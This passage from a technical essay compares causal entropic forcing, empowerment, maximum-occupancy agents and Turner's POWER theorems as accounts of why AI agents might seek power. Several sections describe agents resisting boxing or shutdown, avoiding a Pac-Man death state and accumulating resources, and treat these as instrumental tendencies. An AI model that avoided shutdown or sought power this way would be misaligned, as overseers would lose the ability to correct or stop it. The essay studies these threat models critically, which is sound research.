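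The working formula gives the same answer. Away from any walls, a first push to the left is as likely as an equally strong push to the right, and the later pushes have the same probabilities after either, so the two first pushes get equal weights and cancel. Kappen's result amounts to a fourth limit in which the force vanishes, and it covers the kind of noise that Wissner-Gross and Freer used in their simulations.

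### Possible ways out

Kappen considers several ways a force might still arise. One is absorbing walls, which remove any path that reaches them. Path entropy would then depend on how close the system starts to a wall, but the interesting behaviour would come entirely from the walls. Kappen rejects this explanation, saying that the collisions in all the examples are elastic. He treats a bouncing path as the mirror image of the path the object would have taken without the wall, and concludes that bounces don't change the entropy.

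The mirror argument has a gap, at least for a particle described only by its position. If the particle is right beside a wall, a push into the wall makes it bounce to the same place that an equal push away from the wall would take it. Pairs of outcomes merge, and the one-step entropy falls by exactly 1 bit. Paths that often touch a wall would then have lower entropy, which would push the particle towards the middle of the box. If the description also includes momentum, the two outcomes may have different momenta and so remain distinct, which supports Kappen's objection. A wall effect could more easily explain the particle in the box than the pole, which swings freely.

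Hidden variables are another possible explanation. If the entropy covers only some of the variables, the next observed state can depend on more than the present observed state, and the path entropy is no longer a sum of one-step entropies. Kappen thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the box or the pole. He adds that Wissner-Gross and Freer do not mention hidden variables as a requirement. They say they measure path diversity over all the system's degrees of freedom, which makes this explanation less likely.

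Moving to continuous time does not help either, because the path entropy then has no finite value. As the time step shrinks, the number of steps grows without limit and each one-step entropy falls towards minus infinity. Kappen points out that a *relative* entropy would still be well defined. It compares the system's paths with those of a reference system that has the same noise but a different drift f, and equals the average effort of steering one system so that it behaves like the other. This quantity does depend on the starting state, so its slope could supply a force. But Wissner-Gross and Freer specify no reference system, and the force would depend on which one they chose.

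The supplement to "Causal Entropic Forces" was published with the paper in April 2013, months before Kappen's comment, so it cannot be a reply to him. A reply would have to show where the path entropy varies in the four simulations. Some later work obtains a force by measuring a quantity other than path entropy.

Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, simulated 800 disk-shaped agents on a plane, each subject to a causal entropic force. They generated random hypothetical trajectories for every agent and replaced each trajectory's actual probability with a stand-in based on how widely it spread around its own average position. They then weighted the first push of each trajectory by the logarithm of this spread. A push towards a neighbour tends to produce a cramped trajectory and a push towards open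 space a wide one, so the first pushes no longer cancel. The resulting force moves agents towards open space, but it differs from the slope of S_c. As the trajectories grew longer, the agents arranged themselves into short chains, then labyrinths, then cells.

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) changes the probabilities instead. It interprets the causal entropic principle as making every available future path equally likely, so the path entropy is the logarithm of the number of paths. That number varies from place to place. Over ten steps, an agent in the hall has 31 possible paths, because it can wait throughout or enter one of three rooms at any step. Its path entropy is 4.95 bits, while an agent in the closet has one path and 0 bits.

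Two amateur attempts to recreate the particle in the box score only the end points of random walks. *Notes On Entropic Forcing* describes a program that moves the particle away from crowded outcomes, so that it settles near the centre. A similar program, listed on Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Entropic Forces*, pushes the particle the wrong way, which its programmer attributes to a coding error. Neither is strong evidence about the original simulations. But end points, unlike whole paths, can vary more from one starting position than from another even when the noise is uniform. If the 2013 simulations used a similar shortcut to estimate path probabilities, that would explain why they produced a force when the exact formula gives none.

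### The dice room

A force towards higher path entropy can also lead an agent to give up control. Suppose the junction has a third door, which opens into a dice room with eight alcoves. On every turn, the roll of an eight-sided die determines which alcove the agent occupies next, whatever the agent does.

The eight outcomes are equally likely, so the path entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits per turn. The agent's actions don't affect the outcome, so the noise term in empowerment is also 3 bits, and empowerment is 3 − 3 = 0. The table compares the dice room with the hall and the closet, for an agent that chooses its moves uniformly at random.

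| Place | Path entropy over 1 turn | Path entropy over 10 turns | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice room | 3 bits | 30 bits | 0 bits |
| Hall | 2 bits | 2.67 bits | 2 bits |
| Closet | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The hall gains little from the longer horizon because an agent that moves at random there soon locks itself in a room. An agent that maximises path entropy would therefore go into the dice room, where it has no influence over anything. An agent that maximises empowerment would value the dice room no more than the closet and would go to the hall. In the online discussion of the 2013 paper, a commenter from a research group that works with Polani calls the two concepts essentially identical. They roughly agree when all the variety comes from the agent's own choices, but in this example they lead the agent to different places.

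Kappen's objection does not apply to the dice room because the room is noisier than the rest of the building. In his setting, noise produces a force only when it is uneven, and that force points towards the places from which the system expects the noisiest future. Neither even nor uneven noise gives an agent a reason to acquire influence.

An experiment with a related measure shows that the attraction to noise is a practical problem. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, reward an agent at each step with

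αH(A|s) + βH(S′|s, a)

The first term is the variety of the agent's own actions. The second is the variety of what happens after the agent chooses an action, which is the kind found in the dice room. The agent was in a grid world with four rooms and a source of food in each, and it could move only while it had energy. In one version, one room was noisy, so an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring location whatever action it chose.

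A larger β made the noisy room more attractive, but whether the room attracted or repelled the agent also depended on the discount factor. An agent that gives weight to the distant future has to eat, and it cannot reliably reach food while it is jumping around at random. The need to survive can therefore outweigh the attraction to noise, but only if the noise threatens survival, which it would not do if the room reliably supplied food.

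### Putting both measures in one family

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats empowerment and several related measures as ways of maximising entropy under a constraint. For empowerment the constraint is control, which the dice room lacks. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, build the requirement of control into a version of causal entropic forcing, by treating it and empowerment as special cases of one quantity:

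C = max over p(A) of I(later states; actions)

This is the channel capacity used in empowerment, with adjustable timing. The designer chooses how many steps the agent acts for, how long to wait afterward, and which later states to include.

If the agent acts at every step and only the final state counts, the result is ordinary empowerment. If the agent acts only at the first step and the whole trajectory after it counts, the result is what Tiomkin and colleagues call "kicked" causal entropic forcing. If the agent acts only at the first step and only a single state very far in the future counts, the result is a controlled version of the Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small differences between trajectories grow. The controlled version includes only differences the agent can cause.

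Kicked causal entropic forcing measures how much the later trajectory depends on the kick, and variety from any other source does not count towards the score. In the dice room the kick changes nothing, so the score is 0.

The same change deals with uniform noise. *C-STEP* (2026) derives the capacity for an agent whose actions have deterministic results plus a little Gaussian noise. The capacity equals the largest entropy that the actions can give to the outcome, minus a noise term that is the same in every state, so the noise does not affect which state scores highest. Kappen's calculation contains only this constant noise, because path entropy has no separate term for what the agent could choose to do.

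To calculate the capacity, Tiomkin and colleagues assume that the agent's actions and the noise are both small. Each later state then shifts in proportion to each action, and a table of numbers, the sensitivity matrix, records by how much. The capacity becomes

C = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ)

The ρᵢ come from the sensitivity matrix and measure how strongly the system responds in each independent direction. The σᵢ are the shares of a fixed total power that the agent allocates to those directions. Only the ρᵢ change from one starting state to another, so an agent that maximises C moves toward the states where its actions have the largest effects.

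A pole shows why this leads to balancing. Suppose the pole is a simple pendulum one metre long, and the horizon is half a second, as in Tiomkin and colleagues' pendulum experiment. Gravity resists a small kick when the pole is hanging but amplifies it when the pole is upright, so after half a second the upright pole has moved about 2.3 times as far as the hanging one. Gravity amplifies random pushes in the same way, so Tiomkin and colleagues also include a fixed amount of observation noise, which limits how finely an observer can tell final states apart. Because this noise does not grow with the movement, larger movements are easier to distinguish.

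In tests on a pendulum with a motor limited to 1 newton-metre of torque, all three versions swung the pendulum back and forth until it had enough energy to reach the top, then held it upright with very small torques. Reaching the top took about 13 seconds for ordinary empowerment and about 10 for each of the others. The movements resembled those of an optimal controller with an explicit reward for reaching the top. Ordinary empowerment also balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links.

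The swing-up that Wissner-Gross and Freer reported is therefore possible under uniform noise, without walls or hidden variables, if the score measures the agent's influence. Kicked causal entropic forcing achieves this by replacing the entropy of the paths with the mutual information between actions and paths, so it does not vindicate their original formula. An explanation of power-seeking as a drive towards varied futures needs this version or something like it, because the original can lead an agent into the dice room.

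The linear approximation describes how small pushes alter the trajectory the system would otherwise follow, so it also leaves out the kinds of choice that matter most in the building. Stepping into a closet that locks permanently is a large, irreversible change, and an agent that knows only its sensitivity to small pushes may not detect the lock until the door has closed.

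## The case that option-keeping is a drive of its own

Defenders of the drive view need a reason to expect that intelligent agents in general will tend to keep their options open, including those whose designers gave them some other goal. It is not enough to show that a machine built to keep its options open will do so.

### Control before intelligence

Wissner-Gross gives the boldest reason. In a 2013 interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of all possible futures. This would reverse the usual story, in which people build a very intelligent machine that then decides to take over the world. If he is right, designers could not remove the power-seeking and keep the intelligence, because the power-seeking would be the source of the intelligence.

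He also concluded that a system that maximised causal path entropy would resist "boxing", because confinement removes possible futures. Boxing means confining an AI so that it cannot affect the outside world. He suggested that one might define general intelligence as the result of a physical process that tries to avoid being boxed. He thought it conceivable that an AI that kept rewriting itself would get better and better at maximising its future possibilities.

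The 2013 paper supports much less than this. It reports four simulations, of a particle, a pole and two puzzles with disks, and Kappen's objection leaves it unclear what produced the force in them. According to the interview, the pair's software, Entropica, also played games and made money on stocks. In an earlier experiment, an agent on a pogo stick "broke" the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular way, which Wissner-Gross compared to an AI trying to break out of a box. None of this is among the paper's four simulations. Odd inputs can make a physics simulator fail whatever objective produced them, so the pogo-stick run is weak evidence of an urge to escape.

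Even if the four simulations worked exactly as reported, they would show that a push towards varied futures is enough for some clever-looking behaviour, not that intelligence requires one. An ordinary controller with an explicit goal also swings up a pole. The simulations also don't show whether intelligence depends on the push or the reverse. To calculate the force, the software has to predict where each state could lead, and the programmers built in that ability, which is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

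Wissner-Gross's example from the board game Go fits the any-goal view better than his own. He said that the best Go programs of the time chose the move that preserved the greatest fraction of possible wins. Suppose one move leaves 100 continuations, of which 60 win, and another leaves 1,000, of which 300 win. The Go program would pick the first because 60% is better than 30%, while an agent that only maximized the number of possible futures would pick the second.

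The boxing claim is more plausible if it is restricted to agents that actually maximise path entropy. Such an agent would leave the closet if it could, but it would stay in a locked box that contained the dice room as long as nothing outside was more varied. It is a conjecture that real AI systems are agents of this kind, and Wissner-Gross mostly presented it as one, using words like "may" and "conceivable". He had no general answer to whether such a system would be friendly, though he pointed out that cooperation had emerged in one of his simulations.

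### Reward as fuel

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, who built the noisy room, make a more careful case. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent's goal is to pass through as wide a variety of actions and states as possible, and it seeks food because it needs energy to continue. Most theories of behaviour instead treat movement and exploration as ways of getting rewards such as food. The researchers point to infants, who babble and wave their limbs with no evident reward, and to animals, whose behaviour varies even in familiar surroundings.

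An agent that follows the principle scores a path through actions and states as

R = −Σ γᵗ ln [π(aₜ|sₜ)^α · p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)^β]

Here π is the probability that the agent takes the action, p is the probability of the state that follows, and γ is the discount factor. Less likely actions and outcomes score higher. The average of this score over all paths is the discounted sum of the two entropies from the noisy-room experiment, weighted by α for actions and β for outcomes. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that no other measure meets three conditions: less likely paths score higher, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the score of a path is the sum of the scores of its parts.

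When α is 1, β is 0 and every action has a certain result, the value of a state under the best policy is

V(s) = ln Σ exp[γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the available actions, and s′ is the state each action leads to. A state is valuable if it offers many actions that lead to other valuable states. A dead end has only one action, so its value is 0.

In the building, with γ at 0.9, the hall is worth 2.58 nats. The best policy there is to wait 77% of the time and otherwise enter a room at random, so the agent locks itself in after four or five turns on average. Unlike an empowerment maximiser, it doesn't wait in the hall forever, because always waiting would leave no variety in its actions. Raising γ to 0.99 makes it wait 96% of the time, because it gives more weight to the choices it would lose.

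The main simulations compare such agents with agents that receive ordinary rewards. In one, in the same four-room grid world but without the noise, the occupancy agent explored every room and covered every location unless the food provided very little energy. When its energy ran low, it went almost straight to food. A second agent received rewards for food and made enough random moves to match the first agent's survival, but it spent most of its time near one food source. An agent that moved entirely at random starved early.

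In another simulation, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. The occupancy-maximising mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, leaving the food unguarded. It circled in both directions about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. In a task with a pole balanced on a cart, an episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge of its track. An agent rewarded for survival held the pole nearly upright, while the occupancy agent kept it swinging through a wide range of angles and sometimes took the cart close to the edge. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stand, walk and occasionally jump with no reward for any of these.

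In the last of these simulations, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a pet. When only the agent's own actions counted, it left the fence open about half the time. When β was 1, it almost always did, because the pet's random wandering added to the agent's score. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would also have left the fence open for a ball that bounced around at random.

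These simulations show that option-keeping could be a drive of its own. The agents look after themselves without any reward for doing so, and they vary their behavior when they are safe and have energy to spare. But agents with ordinary rewards also eat and avoid the cat, so only the extra variety sets the occupancy agents apart, and the designers wrote a preference for variety into the formula. Whether animals or trained machines have such a preference is a separate empirical question.

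### A hidden wish to survive

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that their principle implicitly includes a survival instinct. Kiefer argues that this instinct comes from an assumption about death. In the simulations, a dead agent can only stay put forever, so death offers no entropy. When a real organism dies, it loses the boundary between itself and its surroundings, and its matter becomes more disordered. An agent that really wanted as much entropy as possible should therefore find death attractive. The simulated agent avoids death only because the model separates the agent's actions from everything else and assumes that the agent must go on existing in order to act.

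The objection is strongest when β is positive, because the disorder of a decaying body then counts towards the score. Most of the simulations set β to 0, as Kiefer notes, and a corpse has no actions to vary. But someone still had to decide which events count as the agent's actions and when they stop. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, largely accept this point. They write that the pressure to survive enters implicitly, through how designers treat states that end an episode.

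They also show that this constraint does not explain everything the agent does. They put an occupancy agent in a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners, where it could tell whether a source held food only by visiting it. They compared it with an agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents try to reduce uncertainty and reach states they are built to prefer. This second agent had an explicit preference for not running out of energy, so both agents had a reason to stay alive. When the two had similar lifespans and similarly random policies, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the other agent 3.8 times.

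As with empowerment, whether the agent resists shutdown depends on how its model represents it. If the model represents shutdown as a short pause, after which the agent resumes with all its choices intact, the agent has much less reason to resist.

A small change to the formula removes the preference for options. The designer replaces the reward for action entropy with a penalty for departing from a default policy. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the default is to choose evenly among all available actions, the score becomes the entropy of the agent's choices minus the logarithm of the number of actions. An agent choosing at random scores 2 − 2 = 0 in the hall and 0 − 0 = 0 in the closet. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that, with no other reward, the best policy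 is a random walk that ignores even fatal states. A KL term can therefore look like a reward for variety without giving an agent any reason to keep options open.

### An ideal reward maximiser

The most ambitious argument for the drive view centres on a KL term. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that even an ideal agent built only to maximise reward also maximises a form of empowerment. Power-seeking would then be intrinsic to such an agent as well as instrumentally useful to it. A post about the paper, with the same title, makes the stronger claim that these agents "unavoidably exhibit" power-seeking.

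The ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed as a model of perfect general intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe. It gives each a weight, updates the weights as it observes the world, and works out the consequences of every course of action. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Kim and Lee (2026) define AIXI in *A Model-Free Universal AI* as the best policy for a weighted mixture of possible environments.

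Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with self-prediction. It uses its past actions to predict how it will act in future. For each available action, it estimates how much reward it would get if it took that action now and then acted as predicted. It takes the action with the highest estimate and uses the record of that choice to improve its next prediction of itself.

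Hayashi and Takahashi write its rule as

choose the action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) − λ ln [π\*(a|h) / ζ(a|h)]

Here h is the history so far and Q is the expected reward from the question above. ζ is the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, π\* is the optimal policy, and λ is the weight on the second term. The average of that logarithm over the actions of π\* is the KL divergence D between π\* and ζ.

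The link to empowerment comes from a method of approximating mutual information. To compute the mutual information I between actions and what follows them, one needs the probability of each action given what followed. This is often too hard to calculate, so researchers substitute an estimate. The resulting score is called variational empowerment:

variational empowerment = I − D

Here D is the divergence between the true probabilities and the estimate. It is never negative, so the score is a lower bound on I and equals I only when the estimate is perfect. Hayashi and Takahashi then set the true probabilities equal to π\* and the estimate equal to ζ, which makes D the same divergence as in the agent's rule. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π\*, D falls to zero and variational empowerment rises to its maximum. They conclude that AIXI, the limit of this learning process, also maximises empowerment.

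### The weight that may be zero

Hayashi and Takahashi added the term with λ. They say that setting λ to 0 gives back the original Self-AIXI, so the original agent has no such term to reinterpret as empowerment. They express convergence as λD going to zero, but if λ is 0, this is true however badly the agent predicts the optimal policy.

The term is also odd because it requires the optimal policy, which the agent is trying to learn. A positive λ also gives the term the wrong sign. Suppose the optimal policy enters room 2 with probability 0.9, while the agent expects to do so with probability 0.25. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.28, and the rule subtracts it, which discourages the move the agent ought to learn. The appendix gives λ as negative in one place, which would correct the sign, but requires it to be positive elsewhere.

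Learning from reward is not guaranteed to bring ζ to π\*, so a defender who drops the term cannot rely on learning to do so. In the earlier example, an agent with γ at 0.9 does best by going through the hall to room 2. But if it expects to choose at random among the four moves in the hall, it values going right at only about 3.1, compared with 9 for the closet. It goes left, the door locks, and it never gets the chance to correct its expectation about how it would act in the hall.

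Other researchers have found similar gaps in the general theory. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that the original proof assumes Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers, but does not construct a set of policies for which this is true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a counterexample in which Self-AIXI does not converge to AIXI. Kim and Lee recover a slightly weaker guarantee by having the agent sometimes act at random, which makes it nearly optimal in the long run, so the premise can be repaired at least approximately.

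### A tighter bound is not more power

The larger problem remains even if D does go to zero. Reducing D tightens the bound, bringing variational empowerment closer to I, but it doesn't change I itself.

Suppose an agent in the hall gets a reward only in room 2 and knows where that room is. Under the optimal policy, it enters room 2 with certainty. At first the agent expects to make each of its four moves equally often, so D is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. I is 0, because an action that was certain beforehand carries no information. Variational empowerment is therefore −2 bits. Once the agent has learned the optimal policy, D is 0 and variational empowerment has risen to its maximum of 0 bits. But the agent has left the hall, where its empowerment in the original sense was 2 bits, and locked itself in a room where it has none.

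The two quantities differ because they maximise over different things. Ordinary empowerment takes the maximum over all the ways the agent could act, so it measures the options in a state. In the variational version, Hayashi and Takahashi fix the actions to those of the optimal policy and maximise only over the estimate. For a single action, their substitution makes I zero. They set the probability of the action given what followed equal to π\*, which was also its probability beforehand, so what followed gives no information about the action.

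Researchers sometimes use a softer version of the optimal policy that spreads its choices over several actions. The mutual information I could then be positive over longer sequences, but nothing in the agent's rule would favour states where it is high. A designer could add mutual information to the reward, as Leibfried and colleagues did. The agent would then have an option-keeping objective because the designer gave it one, and the argument about AIXI would no longer be needed.

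Hayashi and Takahashi also give an example that doesn't depend on the equations. An agent chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, one where it has a lot of control and one where it has little. They say that a pure reward maximiser might be indifferent, while an empowerment seeker would prefer more control because it offers a better chance of discovering valuable strategies. But a reward maximiser that looks far enough ahead also wants valuable strategies, so it would choose the same region. The example would distinguish the two agents only if the extra options were worthless.

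### Paying for options that are no use

The drive view predicts that an agent that values options for their own sake will give up some reward for options it can never use to get anything else it wants. On the any-goal view, an option is worth no more than the reward it might bring, so an agent that knows an option is useless should give up nothing for it. The sceptical view gives no reason to expect this sacrifice either.

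Suppose a robot must choose permanently between two workshops. One gives a reward of 10 points per step and has no controls. The other gives 9 and has 16 buttons, each of which lights a different lamp. The robot knows that the lamps will never affect its reward. An ordinary reward maximiser chooses the first workshop. If the robot also values each bit of empowerment at β points per step, the second workshop is worth 9 + 4β, so the robot chooses it whenever β is above 0.25, even if it never presses a button. An occupancy maximiser would also favour the second workshop, but it would press all the buttons.

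Doubling the number of buttons to 32 adds one bit, so the pay cut that the robot will accept should grow by β with each doubling. A robot that keeps spare options because it is unsure what its next task will be should instead stop accepting pay cuts once it learns that the buttons are useless. A robot with a habit left over from training, where extra controls usually helped, is harder to tell apart from one with a drive, at least until it has had time to unlearn the habit.

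A milder drive might operate only when everything else is equal, as in Klyubin and colleagues' original advice. An agent with this drive would choose the workshop with the buttons if the pay were the same, but would not accept lower pay to work there. This version is safer for people but much harder to test, because an agent could prefer one of two equally paid workshops for many reasons.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a result that shows how far the stronger kind can go. They describe a machine with a one-digit display and an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the machine starts, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display turns off. In play mode, the display stays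 on and the agent can change the digit by pressing buttons. The digits mean nothing, and the agent already knows how they respond to the buttons.

In play mode, the agent controls a digit on the display. This gives it one bit of empowerment whenever the display is next to respond and none when the alarm is, an average of half a bit. In inspection mode it has none. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises empowerment in this setting skips the inspection, however many steps ahead the measure looks. If the alarm never rings, an agent that skipped the inspection will never know for certain that it won't, because it could always ring later. Suppose there are even odds on whether the alarm will ever ring, and a prize for saying correctly, just after the start, whether it will. An agent that inspects would always win the prize, while the empowerment maximiser would have to guess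 and would lose half the time.

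## The case that almost any goal makes options worth having

On the any-goal view, an agent that doesn't value options for their own sake can still seek power, because so many options are useful for reaching goals. It needs only a goal and enough foresight to see which options would help.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against tampering and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Despite the name, his argument belongs to the any-goal view. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so avoids trouble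 that would get in the way of most of their goals.

Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that concerns the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. Resources help in the same way, and he thinks even a modest goal could lead an agent to gather them without limit. An agent that wants to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made them. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value. The example works only if the agent gives up practically nothing for these resources, because it would soon stop if each check used up even a little of something it wanted.

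A few well-chosen examples can't establish a claim about almost any goal, because the set of possible goals is very large. Turner and colleagues restated the claim so that one can check it by counting goals.

### POWER in the building

Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, took power to be the ability to achieve goals in general. That was an early version of the paper by Turner, Smith and colleagues, which defines the POWER of a state s as

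POWER(s) = average over R of [(1 − γ)/γ] × [V\*(s, R) − R(s)]

R is one of the reward functions under study, and V\*(s, R) is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect from s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the remaining total into a reward per step, so a state from which the agent can get a reward of 1 at every future step scores 1.

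Suppose each place in the building has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. An agent in the closet gets the closet's reward forever, so the closet's POWER is 1/2. An agent in the hall can settle in the best of four places. The largest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so the hall's POWER is 4/5.

The hall is also the better turn for 4/5 of these reward functions, because each of the five places is equally likely to be the best and four of them are on the right. A less patient agent prefers the hall less strongly, because it gives more weight to the reward it gets on the way. It goes right when the closet's reward is below (1 − γ) × the hall's reward + γ × the best reward among the four places on the right. Since the closet's reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below this sum equals the sum's average, (1 − γ)/2 + 4γ/5.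 The chance is 77% when γ is 0.9 and 65% when γ is 0.5.

Most of the agents that go right give up their other options one step later. For three in five reward functions, the agent enters a room that locks, and for one in five it stays in the hall because the hall is the best place.

Each additional option also adds less value, and the decline is quick when rewards cannot exceed 1. Doubling the number of places an agent can choose from 100 to 200 raises its POWER only from 0.990 to 0.995, whereas each doubling adds a full bit of empowerment.

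### Counting votes

The figure of 4/5 depends on drawing rewards at random. Turner and colleagues prove their main theorems without that assumption, by taking any reward function and shuffling which state gets which reward. The full set of shuffled functions is called the reward function's orbit.

One possible reward function gives 10 in the closet, 5 in the hall, and 3, 2 and 0 in the three rooms. Leaving the junction aside, there are 120 ways to assign these five numbers to the five places. These arrangements form an orbit, and Turner and colleagues compare its members to voters. A patient agent does best by going left in the 24 arrangements with the 10 in the closet, which count as votes for left, and by going right in the other 96.

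This can be proved without listing the arrangements. Take any reward function for which going left is optimal, and swap the closet's reward with room 1's. The best place is now on the right, so going right is optimal for the new function. Swapping again restores the original function, so two different functions that favor left can never become the same function that favors right. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many functions that favor right as functions that favor left.

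This argument covers an agent whose only goal is to be in the closet. Its reward function gives 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Moving the 1 to each of the five places in turn gives an orbit of five reward functions, and going right is optimal for four of them. The closet goal is an exception, but the other four are just as simple.

The exchange works only if the environment has a suitable symmetry. Roughly, the futures on the right must include a copy of the futures on the left. For a patient agent, this requires only enough places to end up in, but for an impatient one, timing matters too. Suppose the agent cannot wait in the hall, γ is 0.1, and the rewards per step are 1 in the closet, 0.9 in each room and 0 in the hall. The agent goes left, and it still goes left after the rewards of the closet and room 1 are exchanged, because it prefers 0.9 at once to 1 a step later. The original building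 avoids this problem because the agent can start collecting the hall's reward as soon as it could have started collecting the closet's.

This need for symmetry limits what the theorems can support. Tarsney argues that results with substantial assumptions about the environment or the agent's goals give only limited support to instrumental convergence in Bostrom's broad sense. Turner and colleagues note that the theorems count each shuffled reward function equally, even though designers may be much more likely to write some reward functions than others. Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

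### Shutdown and detours

The result that matters most for AI safety treats shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues consider agents so patient that only their long-run average reward counts. They prove that, for any single state where such an agent could remain, most reward functions in each orbit make it at least as good to end up somewhere else.

For a robot that could idle in the middle of a room, this means only that it will usually not stay on that spot, though it may well cross it. Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave it, so an agent that is going to end up anywhere else must avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a position in Pac-Man where going left means being eaten by a ghost. Death leads to one "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions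 therefore favour staying alive, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues prove their results only for finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and irregular randomness can break the symmetry. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also state that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

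They even show that seeking POWER can be a detour for most goals. The following layout produces the same numbers as their example. An agent stands at a fork. It can go north to a lobby, where it can stay as long as it likes or walk on to a corridor. Or it can go northeast, directly to the corridor, which it must leave at once through one of two doors. Each door opens into a room that locks behind the agent.

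From the lobby the agent can end up in three places, so with uniformly drawn rewards and γ close to 1, the lobby's POWER is 3/4. From the corridor it can end up in two, so the corridor's POWER is 2/3. Going north therefore seeks more POWER. But north is the better move only if the lobby is the best of the three places, which is true for 1/3 of reward functions. For the other 2/3, one of the rooms is best, and going through the lobby only delays the agent. So the definition of POWER does not by itself imply that optimal agents tend to seek it. The theorems suit forks in which each choice closes off the places reachable through the other, as in the building.

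### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Both measures score a state by what an agent could do from it, and both rate the dice room as worthless. An agent's outcome there depends only on the die, so its POWER is 1/2, the same as in the closet. But Turner and colleagues describe cases where they think empowerment measures control incorrectly.

One such case compares two floor plans for a house. In both, the agent enters one of two passages, then on the next step must enter a room, where it stays. In the *forked* house, the left passage leads only to the left room and the right passage only to the right room. In the *crossed* house, each passage leads to both rooms.

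In both houses, the agent can be in either of two passages after one step, and in either of two rooms after two or more steps. Empowerment is therefore 1 bit in both houses at every horizon. But if there is a reward of 1 in the left passage and another in the right room, the agent can collect both in the crossed house and only one in the forked house.

POWER reflects this difference. With evenly drawn rewards and γ at 0.5, it is 0.67 at the entrance of the crossed house and 0.62 at the entrance of the forked one. The gap closes as γ approaches 1, because the agent goes through the passage only once and a very patient agent gives little weight to a single step.

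Turner and colleagues accept that one could adjust empowerment, perhaps by measuring the agent's influence over whole trajectories instead of later states. The forked house has two trajectories and the crossed house four, so the adjusted scores would be 1 bit and 2 bits.

They also object that in some environments empowerment never converges as its horizon grows. For example, suppose an agent must move at every step between a central room and two side rooms. Starting from the centre, it can be in either of two places after an odd number of steps but only one after an even number, so its empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0. If each room's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because an optimal agent spends half its time in the centre and half in the better side room.

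POWER replaces the fixed horizon with the discount factor γ, which still affects the rankings. Turner's early version compares a state that offers two destinations immediately with one that offers three after one step. The three delayed options give more POWER only if γ is above 2/3. In the building, the junction's POWER is 5/6 when γ is close to 1, slightly more than the hall's, but only 0.73 when γ is 0.5. The comparison with empowerment is also a little one-sided, because POWER, unlike empowerment, requires someone to choose a range of reward functions, and different ranges can rank the same states differently.

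### Agents that are far from optimal

Turner has since become much more critical of his early theorems. In May 2023 he added a note to his post about them, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (MDPs are environments made up of states and actions, like the building). He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because, he said, it gives a very unrealistic picture of the role of reward. Training uses reward to adjust a neural network, and the resulting agent need not pursue reward.

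By then he had co-written a sequel that relies less on this picture. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents act optimally. It instead requires that someone can *retarget* the agent's decisions by changing a parameter, such as its reward function.

They return to Pac-Man with three outcomes: death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and an agent that picks the highest dies under two of them and survives under four. Another of their agents shows the same tendency without having utilities. It receives a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so it survives under five settings out of six.

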